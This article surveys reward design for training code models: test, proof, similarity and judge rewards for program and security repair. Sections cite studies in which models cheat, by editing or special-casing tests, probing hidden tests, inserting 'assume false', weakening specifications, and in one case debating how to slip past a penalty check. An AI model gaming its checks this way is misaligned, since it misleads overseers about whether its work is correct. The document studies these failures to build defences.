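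Besides making mistakes that the tests miss, a policy can write code to pass the tests without solving the task. It may recognise the test inputs and return stored answers, alter the test files, interfere with how the tests compare values, or end the run before a check can fail. *MiMo-V2.6*, a 2026 report on a family of open models, describes another method seen during the models' training, in which agents that were supposed to repair a project downloaded a later version that already contained the fix.

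It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a program that passes by cheating may look like one that passes honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by creating tasks that no correct program can pass. They used a language model to change the tests to contradict the task description. If a function should return 4, for example, the changed test might expect 5, or the suite might contain one test expecting 4 and another expecting 5. They instructed the models to follow the description, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counts as cheating.

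The impossible tasks included 349 from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in two versions, one with a single altered value and one with contradictory tests. With one altered value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

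On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the test files in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing and code that returned different results when called repeatedly with the same input. Models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need to understand a project fairly well before it can find a shortcut.

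These tests measure only how models behave after training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed models through training in an environment built for studying reward hacking, then tested them on HumanEval. The share of passing solutions that exploited the tests rose from 4% before training to 41% afterwards for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward alone doesn't explain the rise, because supervised training on example solutions, which came before reinforcement learning, also increased the rate. But reinforcement learning increased it further in every model, and the behavior carried over to problems outside the training environment.

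Cheating also distorts measurements of ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depends on how METR counts attempts that exploited bugs or broke the rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
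| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. A training reward based only on passing would treat these attempts the same way as the last row.

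A model that learns to cheat on tests may also behave worse in other ways. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models trained in the company's production coding environments. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post, the researchers also trained the models on synthetic documents and found strong and consistent "emergent misalignment". In emergent misalignment, narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour, such as deception or malicious advice on unrelated topics.

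In the post, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to exploit rewards and sometimes found new ways to do so in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more harmful in general. The synthetic documents may explain why the results differ, but so may the models and environments. Together, the studies suggest that reward hacking can lead to wider harm but does not always do so.

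### How well the defences work

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the cheating rate fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. The problem description can also give the tests away, so *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) excludes problems whose only public test appears in the question.

A model may still be able to find the answer when the test files are hidden. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol using intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. The MiMo developers found that building a project with the human fix in place can leave behind files that reveal the fix. After cleaning up their training environments, they searched for remaining weaknesses and found many. Hiding tests also doesn't stop weak tests from accepting ordinary mistakes.

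The additional tests in HardTests raised precision on the 7-billion-parameter model's programs from 61% to 79%, at about $0.23 per problem. The method needs known correct solutions to calculate the expected outputs. Models are less good at finding the faults themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), tests written by Qwen3-32B exposed 43.8% of faults overall and only 21.2% of those that made a program too slow, though newer models may do better.

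Extra tests can also reject correct code. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes one generated suite that caught a wrong program only by using inputs so demanding that most correct programs also timed out. The researchers therefore ran every new test on programs known to be correct and limited how many the tests could reject. Even a large suite covers only some of the possible inputs, which is one reason researchers are interested in formal proof.

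Zhong and colleagues let the models read the tests but restored the original test files before scoring. This preserved more of the models' legitimate performance than hiding the tests did, and it worked especially well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing the tests. It did not prevent special-casing or interference with comparisons, because models make those changes in the program itself.

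The strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but reduced o3's only from more than 85% to 33%. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Such gains might not survive training. If 1% of rollouts cheat on an impossible task, about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one that cheats. Only the cheating rollouts would earn a reward, and a model that stopped to report the faulty test would count as a failure under an all-or-nothing reward.

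Another language model can read the code, or a record of how the policy wrote it, and look for cheating. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, such reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. One change that satisfied the altered test but contradicted the task went undetected because the model described it as support for older versions of the software.

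A reviewer can also be wrong about whether a defence works. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a language model read newly written tests and judged whether they would block known wrong patches. The researchers could check 61 of its positive judgments by running the tests on both the human fix and the wrong patch, and 30 were wrong. The model also classed seven vulnerable tasks as repaired when only one had been.

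## Can a reward check behaviour beyond the tests?

A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. Tests can therefore check only a sample of the inputs, and any conclusion about the rest has to come from reasoning about the code.

That reasoning is also limited, because Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends on what the program does, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For example, "returns the larger of its two inputs" is such a property, but "contains an `if` statement" is not, because it concerns only the program's text.

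A short argument shows why Rice's theorem holds for this example. For any program P, we can write a function that runs P and then returns the larger of `a` and `b`. This function is correct exactly when P finishes, so a perfect checker for the task could decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

The theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs and checkers that sometimes answer "unknown", as program verifiers do. A sound verifier accepts a program only when it has found a proof, so it never accepts one that breaks its specification, but it fails to confirm some correct programs.

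### How a proof becomes a reward

Dafny, a language from Microsoft Research, lets programmers write the specification next to the code. This method, similar to an example in Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, adds up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
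    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which must be true of the input when the method is called. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which must be true of the result. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The invariants here are part of the proof, not the specification.

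The verifier receives the whole file and works out what it has to prove. For this method, there are four main proof obligations:

1. The invariants are true at the start. Both `i` and `s` are 0, and the precondition guarantees that `n` is at least 0.
2. Each pass keeps them true. If `s` equals i(i + 1)/2, adding i + 1 gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next value of `i`.
3. The postcondition is true at the end. The loop stops when `i` equals `n`, and the second invariant then gives the required sum.
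4. The loop does stop, because `n - i` falls by 1 on each pass and never goes below 0.

Dafny passes the obligations to a solver called Z3, which searches for values that would break them. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the proof covers every `n` from 0 upwards, and nobody has to run the method. Otherwise, Dafny lists the obligations it could not prove, with the kind and location of each. Without the second invariant, for example, it would report that the postcondition might not hold, even though the method still computes the right sum. A model therefore has to write both a correct program and a proof that the verifier can check.

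The simplest proof reward is 1 if everything verifies and 0 otherwise. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, instead use the list of failures to give partial credit. They count the obligations of each kind before the model starts, then calculate:

obligation score = sum of (weight × share proved) ÷ sum of weights

When the model has to write the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks 0.5, and invariants and termination 0.25. Suppose a task has two postconditions and three safety checks on array bounds. A program that meets all three safety checks but only one postcondition scores (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 3/3) ÷ 1.5 = 0.67. A complete proof scores 1 and earns a bonus of 2. Since the counts don't change, the model can't raise its score by adding invariants that are trivially true.

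### Training on a given specification

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs written by people. In one task, the model received correct code and had to write the proof. In the other, it received only the specification and had to write both the code and the proof. It could call the verifier and revise its answer for up to 20 turns.

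| Training | Proof only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised, on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| All-or-nothing proof reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Graded proof reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The figures show how many held-out tasks the model fully verified. Partial credit made little difference to writing proofs but a large difference to writing code. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing reward, which gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails. That may not fully explain why the results differed, since the untrained model was about equally good at writing proofs and code.

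Other details make the 93.5% less impressive. Ma and colleagues chose each trained model's best checkpoint by its score on the held-out tasks, which tends to inflate the results. A second model, trained only to write proofs, also helped with the code task. Without it, the result was 88.7%. Smaller models gained only 8 to 13 percentage points on that task. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, verified 97.6% under the same conditions without this training.

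Some of the skill carried over to another language. On a set of Rust tasks checked by a different verifier, Verus, the trained model's success rate at writing code and proof rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although its training had included no Rust.

### Specifications that are too weak

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a method must return the larger of two non-negative numbers, and its specification has two lines:

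```
ensures m >= a && m >= b
ensures m == a || m == b
```

`m := a + b` verifies with only the first line, although it returns 5 for the inputs 2 and 3, and `m := a` verifies with only the second. Together, the lines allow only the right answer. `ensures true` is vacuous because it accepts any result.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 618 Dafny tasks adapted from APPS. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled and 0 otherwise. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.539, but some of it came from shortcuts. In one task, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model passed with `result := 0`. In another, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model wrote a correct program by calling that function instead of implementing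 an algorithm. Tan examined only five held-out tasks in this way, so the share of the reward that came from shortcuts is unknown.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 tasks for how faithful each specification was to the task, how much of the answer it gave away, and how difficult the task was. Filtering on these ratings kept about half of the tasks. In a new run on those, the final held-out reward was only 0.097. The drop doesn't measure how much the model had been exploiting weak specifications, because the two runs used different tasks and the filter also removed easy ones. The reward of 0.097 also doesn't mean that 9.7% of programs verified, since a model whose programs nearly all compiled but never verified would get about the same reward.

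A third run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gave it up to four attempts per task, showing it the verifier's messages after each failure. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. At the end of training, about 67% of individual attempts compiled but only about 10% verified, which is lower than 31.1% because every unsolved task adds four failed attempts. In a sample of the logs, 87 of 90 successes came on the first attempt, so training improved the model's first drafts much more than its ability to repair a failed proof.

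### Changing the specification instead of the program

A policy can also weaken a good specification. It can delete a postcondition, add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs, or insert `assume false`, which lets the verifier prove anything.

To prevent this, Ma and colleagues compare the specification in each submission with the original, clause by clause. They also search for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. A submission that changes the specification loses 1 point and the bonus. One that contains an unproved assumption loses 3 points, so it scores at most −2, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

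One training episode shows why the penalty is so large. No program could meet the task's specification, so the model added an assumption, and the verifier accepted the result. In its next output after the penalty, the model discussed whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check. By the end of training, such violations had fallen to nearly zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% of submissions when the model wrote code for a second set of tasks, based on real Python projects.

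These checks have two gaps. The list of forbidden commands has to be complete for each language, and a specification that was weak from the start still passes the comparison if it is left unchanged.

### When the model writes the specification

In *Re:Form*, the model receives finished code and writes its specification. Yan and colleagues first gave a "syntax reward" for compiling, which is a validity reward, and a "verification reward" when Dafny proved that the code met the specification. A weak specification was the easiest way to earn the reward, and some of the model's postconditions had nothing to do with the code, such as `500 <= 5000`.

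They then added a "subset reward", which uses the verifier to compare the new specification with a reference. It requires two proofs:

- reference precondition ⇒ new precondition
- reference precondition ⇒ (new postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition)

The first proof shows that the new specification covers at least the same inputs as the reference, and the second shows that it constrains the result at least as tightly. In the larger-number example, the second proof would fail for a specification with only the first line, because `m = a + b` satisfies that line but not the full reference.

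| Training of the 14-billion-parameter model | Compiles | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 94.3% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Validity and proof rewards | 99.4% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| The same, plus the subset reward | 99.0% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Without the subset reward, the share of verified specifications rose by almost 30 percentage points, but the share that matched the reference rose by only 3. For the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), the verified share rose from 33.6% to 92.8%, while the matching share rose from 18.0% to 20.7%. With the subset reward, the large model produced fewer verified specifications but many more useful ones. On harder programs that combined several functions, the best 14-billion-parameter model verified only 14.0%, compared with 8.3% after supervised training alone.

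The references in *Re:Form* came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can be weak. Once a new specification is as strong as its reference, the subset reward gives no incentive to strengthen it further. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference with examples of wrong behaviour. It runs the program on an input, records the output, and changes it to a value the program would never return for that input. A good specification should reject the input paired with the altered output. For the inputs 2 and 3, the line `m >= a && m >= b` rejects an output of 2 but accepts 5, so it would score one half on those two examples.

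Half of the total reward depends on the share of altered pairs that the specification rejects, and only a verified specification can earn it. Without this requirement, a specification could earn that half with `ensures false`, which rejects every pair, altered or correct. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification step in a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rejection rate rose from 22.2% to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

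With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter model rejected 24.3% of altered pairs on a set of harder programs, compared with 17.6% with a reward like the one in *Re:Form*. About 78.5% of its outputs compiled, but only 10.4% passed verification. *VeriEquivBench*, a 2025 benchmark, also avoids human-written references by using an automated equivalence score to judge specifications.

All of these rewards measure how well a specification describes the code, so if the code has a bug, an exact specification describes the bug too.

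### Comparing behaviour with a reference program

When there is no written specification, a trusted program can serve as one. An equivalence reward checks whether the new program behaves like the trusted one, even if their code differs. Rice's theorem applies here as well, so no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

Symbolic execution is one way to look for differences between two programs. It runs each program with symbols instead of numbers and records the condition for each path through the code. For `return a if a > b else b`, one path returns `a` when `a > b`, and the other returns `b` when `a <= b`. A solver can compare these paths with those of the version with the comparison reversed and find an input, such as `a = 1` and `b = 0`, that gives different results. Loops make this harder because each extra pass creates a new path, so tools usually stop at some limit.

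*CoTran* (2023), an early system for translating code between languages, used feedback from a compiler and from a solver based on symbolic execution. *CoTran* reports more translations that compiled and matched the original program's behaviour than earlier tools produced. Translation suits this kind of reward because the original program is always available as the reference.

Rewards for hardware design can also compare code with a reference. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Verilog, a language for describing circuits. An automated testbench feeds inputs to each new design and checks its outputs against those of a reference design. On the first attempt, the trained model solved 68.8% of the problems in the VerilogEval v2 benchmark, and 72.9% and 68.0% in two versions of the RTLLM benchmark. The model had supervised training on reasoning examples before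 reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how much the equivalence reward contributed.

This is an execution reward, not a proof reward, because the testbench tries only some of the possible inputs. *VeriReason* (2025), another Verilog system, generates at least 100 sets of inputs per design, some aimed at particular requirements and some random. A reference gives the testbench the expected output for any input it generates, but the testbench also treats any mistake in the reference as correct.

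### Which software has a usable specification

Proof rewards work best where a few lines of logic can define the right answer. A sorting function, for example, must return the same items in sorted order. The median specification in DafnyBench is 16 lines long. Some critical systems justify far more effort. Yan and colleagues say that proving seL4, an operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

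Most software has no formal specification, and writing one takes time even for simple code. Yan and colleagues cite a project in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours to annotate 50 beginner-level programs. Yan and colleagues themselves found only about 1,200 usable Dafny files in public sources, so they generated most of their training data by translating Python. Some requirements, such as an easy-to-use interface, are hard to express in logic.

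Ma and colleagues took their Python tasks from SWE-Proof, which adds formal specifications, with a median length of 117 lines, to the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Each specification describes a small Python program that models the behaviour the fix should produce, and the verifier checks that model instead of the project's own code. When they also asked for a patch to the project, the best results after training with the second, proof-writing model were 88.1% for verified programs and 72.5% for patches that passed the project's tests, compared with 89.9% and 68.8% without it.

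## What can reward a repair that cannot be run?

Few bug fixes in public code have a formal specification, and many can't be tested either. A reward for such a repair has to be based on the patch itself, which is usually compared with the human fix or judged by a language model.

### Why tests are often unavailable

An execution reward needs a project that builds and a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. As explained earlier, it is hard to rebuild old projects and to run many of them at once. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that earlier teams who ran their patches in containers trained on only about 10,000 different tasks.

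Even a project that builds may have no test for the bug. If all its tests pass before and after the human fix, a model scored on them would earn full reward for returning the faulty code unchanged.

Security bugs are harder still, because the program usually works normally until someone attacks it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a C function that decodes a network address into a 64-byte buffer and prints the buffer. If decoding fails, the buffer still holds whatever was in that part of memory, and the function prints that instead. The fix adds one line:

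`if (plenbytes < 0) return plenbytes;`

The variable `plenbytes` holds the decoder's result, which is negative when decoding fails. On a valid address, the function prints the same text with or without this line, so ordinary tests can't detect the bug. A useful test would need a malformed address and a tool that detects reads of uninitialised memory, because the program might print a few stray bytes without crashing.

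### Learning from merged pull requests

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne et al., 2025) trained a model on real bug fixes without running any of the model's patches during training. The data came from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge if they accept them. A merged pull request that fixes a reported issue supplies a description of the problem, the code before the fix and the accepted patch.

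The team assembled 24 million merged pull requests by combining copies of 4.6 million repositories with GitHub's activity records from 2015 to August 2024. About 11 million remained after they removed changes made by bots, empty changes and very large ones. They also excluded every project in SWE-bench, which they needed for evaluation. For training, they chose pull requests that changed program code and were linked to an issue asking for a bug fix.

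In early experiments, the prompt contained only the files that the human fix had changed, and the model learned to edit every file it received. Wei and colleagues therefore used another language model to pick related files that the fix had left alone, and added those to the prompt. The policy reads the issue and the full files, reasons about the problem and writes its changes as search-and-replace edits. The reward has two cases:

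- −1 if the edits are in the wrong format
- otherwise, the `difflib` ratio between the policy's patch and the merged patch, from 0 to 1

Because the ratio compares only the changes, the policy can't earn a high score by returning a long file unchanged.

The starting model was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Training took 1,600 steps with 32 tasks per step and 16 rollouts per task, so the system scored 819,200 outputs. Training used at most 51,200 different tasks, which is less than 0.5% of the 11 million pull requests but about five times as many as the container-based projects had.

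To measure repair skill alone, Wei and colleagues gave each model the files that needed changing and let it submit one patch for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Edits in the correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, untrained | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, majority vote over 20 samples | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Supervised training | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

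The untrained model could not have solved more than 12.2% of the issues, because the rest of its edits were unusable. Much of SWE-RL's improvement over it may therefore come from learning the format. The supervised model is a better comparison, since it had also mastered the format, and SWE-RL solved 26 more issues than it did. Both models learned from the same pull requests, although the supervised training also included synthetic explanations and general data.

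The model also improved at writing functions, which was not part of this training. On HumanEval+, which checks functions with tests, it scored 79.9%, compared with 76.2% for the starting model and 73.2% for the supervised model. This is some evidence that a model can learn more from a text-similarity reward than how to imitate particular patches.

### Graded similarity and exact match

Wei and colleagues also trained a version that earned a reward of 1 for a patch identical to the merged one and 0 for any other correctly formatted patch. It learned the format about as well as the original, but its repairs improved less. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training.

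Exact match is a very sparse reward, because two programmers rarely write the same patch. If none of the 16 rollouts matches, their scores differ only by whether the patch is in the correct format, so the policy can learn the format but nothing about the bug.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage correct fixes that look different from the merged patch. Their experiment shows only that graded similarity works better than exact match. They did not train a version with test results as the reward.

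### Tests return when the model is used

The best-known result from *SWE-RL*, solving 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, depended on running code. For each of the benchmark's 500 issues, the model wrote 500 patches and a set of reproduction tests, which try to trigger the reported bug. The system ran the patches on the 30 highest-ranked tests and submitted the patch that performed best.

The number of patches made a large difference. With 30 tests per issue, the model solved 33.6% of issues when choosing from 20 patches, 40.0% with 160, and 41.0% with 500. With 500 patches, adding tests raised the share solved from 38.8% to 41.0%, with no further gain beyond 20 tests.

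The reward made training possible without a working environment, but the 41.0% result still required one for every issue. For a project that can't run, the single-patch result of 34.8% is a better guide, though it assumes that someone has already identified the right files. Wei and colleagues listed the large number of samples among the method's limitations and planned to add execution to training.

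### A language model as the judge

*Nemotron-Cascade* replaces most of the text comparison with a judge reward. The judge is Kimi-Dev-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters. It reads the policy's patch and the human patch and answers yes or no to whether they are similar in meaning. The full reward is:

- 1 if the patch is identical to the human patch
- 0 if it leaves the code unchanged
- −1 if it can't be parsed
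- otherwise, the probability that the judge assigns to "yes"

Using the probability turns a yes-or-no question into a graded reward. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the patch earns 0.7.

The NVIDIA team compared this reward with a version that used text similarity in the last case. Training with each reward started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, before any reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The team also tried each reward with a cutoff that set scores below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four attempts per issue.

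| Reward | Correct files supplied | Four files found by a search system |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Text similarity with cutoff | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Judge | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge with cutoff | 42.9% | 42.1% |

The judge reward did better than text similarity in all four matched comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The best versions of the two rewards differed by 0.2 points with the correct files (about one issue out of 500) and by 0.7 points with the search system (about three or four issues). With the search system, the best text-similarity reward improved on the starting model by 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the judge. The four attempts repeat only the evaluation, so they don't show whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

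The cutoff raised results by 0.2 and 0.4 points with the text similarity reward and lowered them by 0.1 and 0.2 points with the judge. *Nemotron-Cascade* explains that text similarity scores below 0.5 are unreliable, while low ratings from the judge are still informative.

GRPO makes this explanation plausible. Suppose four patches for the same bug score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Without the cutoff, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so the policy learns to prefer the last patch. With the cutoff, all four score 0 and cause no update. Skipping the update helps if the scores differ only because of wording, as they may with text similarity, but it hurts if the last patch is closer to fixing the bug, which a good judge might detect. However, the measured effects are so small that they could also be due to chance.

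A weaker judge could be easier to exploit. The NVIDIA team compared reward models of different sizes in a separate part of its training, which rewarded helpful answers to general questions. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters, but answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The team did not repeat this comparison for code repair.

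### Rewarding a security fix

SWE-bench has tests, so Wei et al. and the NVIDIA team could at least evaluate their finished models by running the patches. Research on vulnerability repair often has no tests for either training or evaluation.

The early systems used similarity rewards. Islam and colleagues trained CodeGen2, an older code model, on C and C++ repairs with the CodeBLEU and BERTScore rewards described earlier. They called the result SecureCode, but Masud and colleagues call it PairCode. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) describes the reward for the related SecRepair as a combination of unit tests, similarity and a bonus for removing unsafe patterns. This conflicts with both of the accounts mentioned earlier, which also conflict with each other. The three accounts differ too much for SecRepair to count as evidence for any one kind of reward.

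CodeBLEU and BERTScore don't measure whether an attack still works. Neither does the broader similarity reward in *SeCuRepair*, which also compares control flow and gives zero to patches that don't parse. Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on explanations and patches written by GPT-5 mini. They then used reinforcement learning, starting with repairs that changed one or two places in a function and gradually adding repairs that changed more than five.

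The evaluation used two collections of vulnerable C and C++ functions, with CodeBLEU as the main measure. No project appeared in both the training and test data.

| Model | BigVul | PrimeVul-AVR |
|---|---|---|
| VulMaster, an earlier repair system | 26.33 | 11.62 |
| GPT-4o | 25.90 | 23.41 |
| *SeCuRepair*, supervised training only | 29.62 | 25.92 |
| *SeCuRepair*, with reinforcement learning | 36.13 | 31.27 |

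These results are hard to interpret because the reward and the evaluation overlap. Three of the four parts of the reward (BLEU, syntax tree and data flow) are also parts of CodeBLEU. Training the model to raise those scores should raise CodeBLEU even if its patches don't get any safer. The same problem affects a comparison of rewards in the paper, in which training with the full reward gave a CodeBLEU score 7.67% higher, in relative terms, than training with BLEU alone.

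The human evaluation is more informative, since a person can recognise a correct fix that is written differently. Four experts in security and C++ rated 309 patches from each of three systems, on a scale of 1 to 5, by how close in meaning they were to the human fix. *SeCuRepair* averaged 2.83, GPT-4o 2.63 and VulMaster 1.99. Yang and colleagues call a patch rated 3 or higher a "workable draft", and 58% of *SeCuRepair*'s patches reached that level, but only 10% got a 5. The experts compared the patches with the human fix, so even these ratings don't show that a patch would stop an attack.

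### Can a judge recognise a security fix?

Yang and colleagues decided against a judge reward because research from 2024 had found that even advanced language models often fail to distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version. Newer models may be better at this. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) did use a judge in *Vul-R2*, but they began with an easier task.

In that exercise, the policy gets a multiple-choice question in which one option is the human patch and the others are its own failed patches. The policy has to choose the correct option and write out the patch. This gives it practice in recognising a good fix before it can write one reliably.

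The policy then writes repairs without any options. A second model, the critic, decides whether each patch fixes the vulnerability, and the reward has two parts:

- for the answer, −2 if the critic rejects the patch, or 1 plus its similarity to the human patch if the critic accepts it
- for the format, 1 if the output has the required layout, or −1 if it doesn't

The critic is a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, that Wen and colleagues prompted for the task, although Masud and colleagues describe it as a learned verifier.

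The network-address bug shows how much depends on the critic. A patch that adds `if (plenbytes > 0) return plenbytes;` reverses the comparison, so the function would return early on valid addresses and still print leftover memory on bad ones. Its `difflib` similarity to the human fix is 0.97, because 35 of the line's 36 characters match. Another patch might initialize the buffer to an empty string, `char buf[64] = "";`, which should prevent the leak. It looks quite different from the human fix, so suppose its similarity is 0.2.

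If the critic judges both patches correctly, the one with the reversed comparison gets an answer reward of −2 and the working one gets 1.2. If the critic accepts both, the broken patch gets 1.97, which is more than the working patch's 1.2. A critic that accepted everything would add 1 to every answer's score and have no effect on the advantages, so the answer reward would be equivalent to similarity alone.

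As with weak tests, the critic's mistakes matter most when correct patches are rare. If 10% of the policy's patches work, and the critic accepts 90% of those and 30% of the others, only a quarter of the rewards go to patches that work.

Wen and colleagues report their main results as exact matches with the human patch. On PrimeVul, *Vul-R2* beat the best earlier method by 11.27% and repaired 49 more vulnerabilities by this measure. It also improved exact matches by 8.78% on SVEN, a second collection that it was not trained on.

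Exact match is much stricter than CodeBLEU. A patch that matches the human fix is as safe as that fix, but a correct patch written differently counts as a failure. Exact match can also reward a model's familiarity with a project. Yang and colleagues found that the exact-match scores of earlier systems fell by 88–90% when the test projects did not appear in the training data. Every model they evaluated in this way scored below 5%, so they left the measure out of their main results.

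Testing whether a vulnerability is gone means trying to exploit it. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) evaluates repairs with working exploits and found that language models generally repaired vulnerabilities poorly, though larger models with stronger reasoning did better. Much stronger models have appeared since. An exploit alone is not enough, because a patch that deletes the vulnerable feature also stops the attack. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark for Python, therefore pairs exploits with tests of normal functions. Exploits and tests together could also serve as an execution reward, but someone would first have to build the exploit and the environment for each vulnerability.

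*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, which adapts resources from vulnerability detection to create coding tasks and train a reward model for secure code generation. According to the paper, earlier methods often made code more secure but substantially less useful. A reward model that scores the security of repairs could cause the same problem if no other part of the reward checked that the program still worked.

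### More projects that can run

Over the same period, researchers built more environments in which a model can run its repairs. Wei and colleagues describe SWE-Gym (2024) as the first open training environment for software engineering agents. Its developers used it for supervised training, and their 32-billion-parameter model solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Verified. R2E-Gym (2025) combines tests with verifiers that evaluate a patch without running it. DeepSWE, the 2025 agent described earlier, used test results as its training reward.

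Two of the 2026 projects mentioned earlier continue this work. Scale-SWE builds environments automatically, and Arctic-SWE strengthens their tests. As this work becomes easier, more repairs that once had only a reference patch can have an execution reward.

Masud and colleagues, who surveyed papers up to December 2025, found that execution was the most common basis for rewards in this field and that rewards from learned evaluators were growing fastest. But these evaluators often have a supporting role. DeepSWE, for example, used a verifier only to choose among finished patches. Satori-SWE, which also resolves software issues, trained with learned ratings and could use tests when selecting a patch.

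Rewards that don't run code remain useful where an environment is missing or too expensive. For this reason, NVIDIA still relied on a judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). For vulnerability repair, Masud and colleagues suggest a learned evaluator where similarity is too weak a signal. They also advise checking that any substitute for execution correlates with real success.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

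In published results, a reward that does not run the repair can look as good as one that does. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that its 14-billion-parameter model, trained on repairs scored by a judge, solved 43.1% of SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt. It reports 42.2% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSWE, which was trained with tests.

But the reward is only one of many differences between the two projects. They started from different base models. Before its repair training, the NVIDIA model had already been trained with reinforcement learning on competition problems, with a reward of 1 for passing every test, so execution also contributed to its final result. DeepSWE is an agent that works on a project over many steps, whereas the NVIDIA system finds the files, writes a patch and validates it in separate stages.

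Selecting among several patches can improve results more than changing the reward. When the NVIDIA system generated 32 patches per issue and used tests to select one, the 14-billion-parameter model's result rose from 43.1% to 53.8%. This 10.7-point gain is almost ten times the largest difference in results between the judge and text-similarity rewards.

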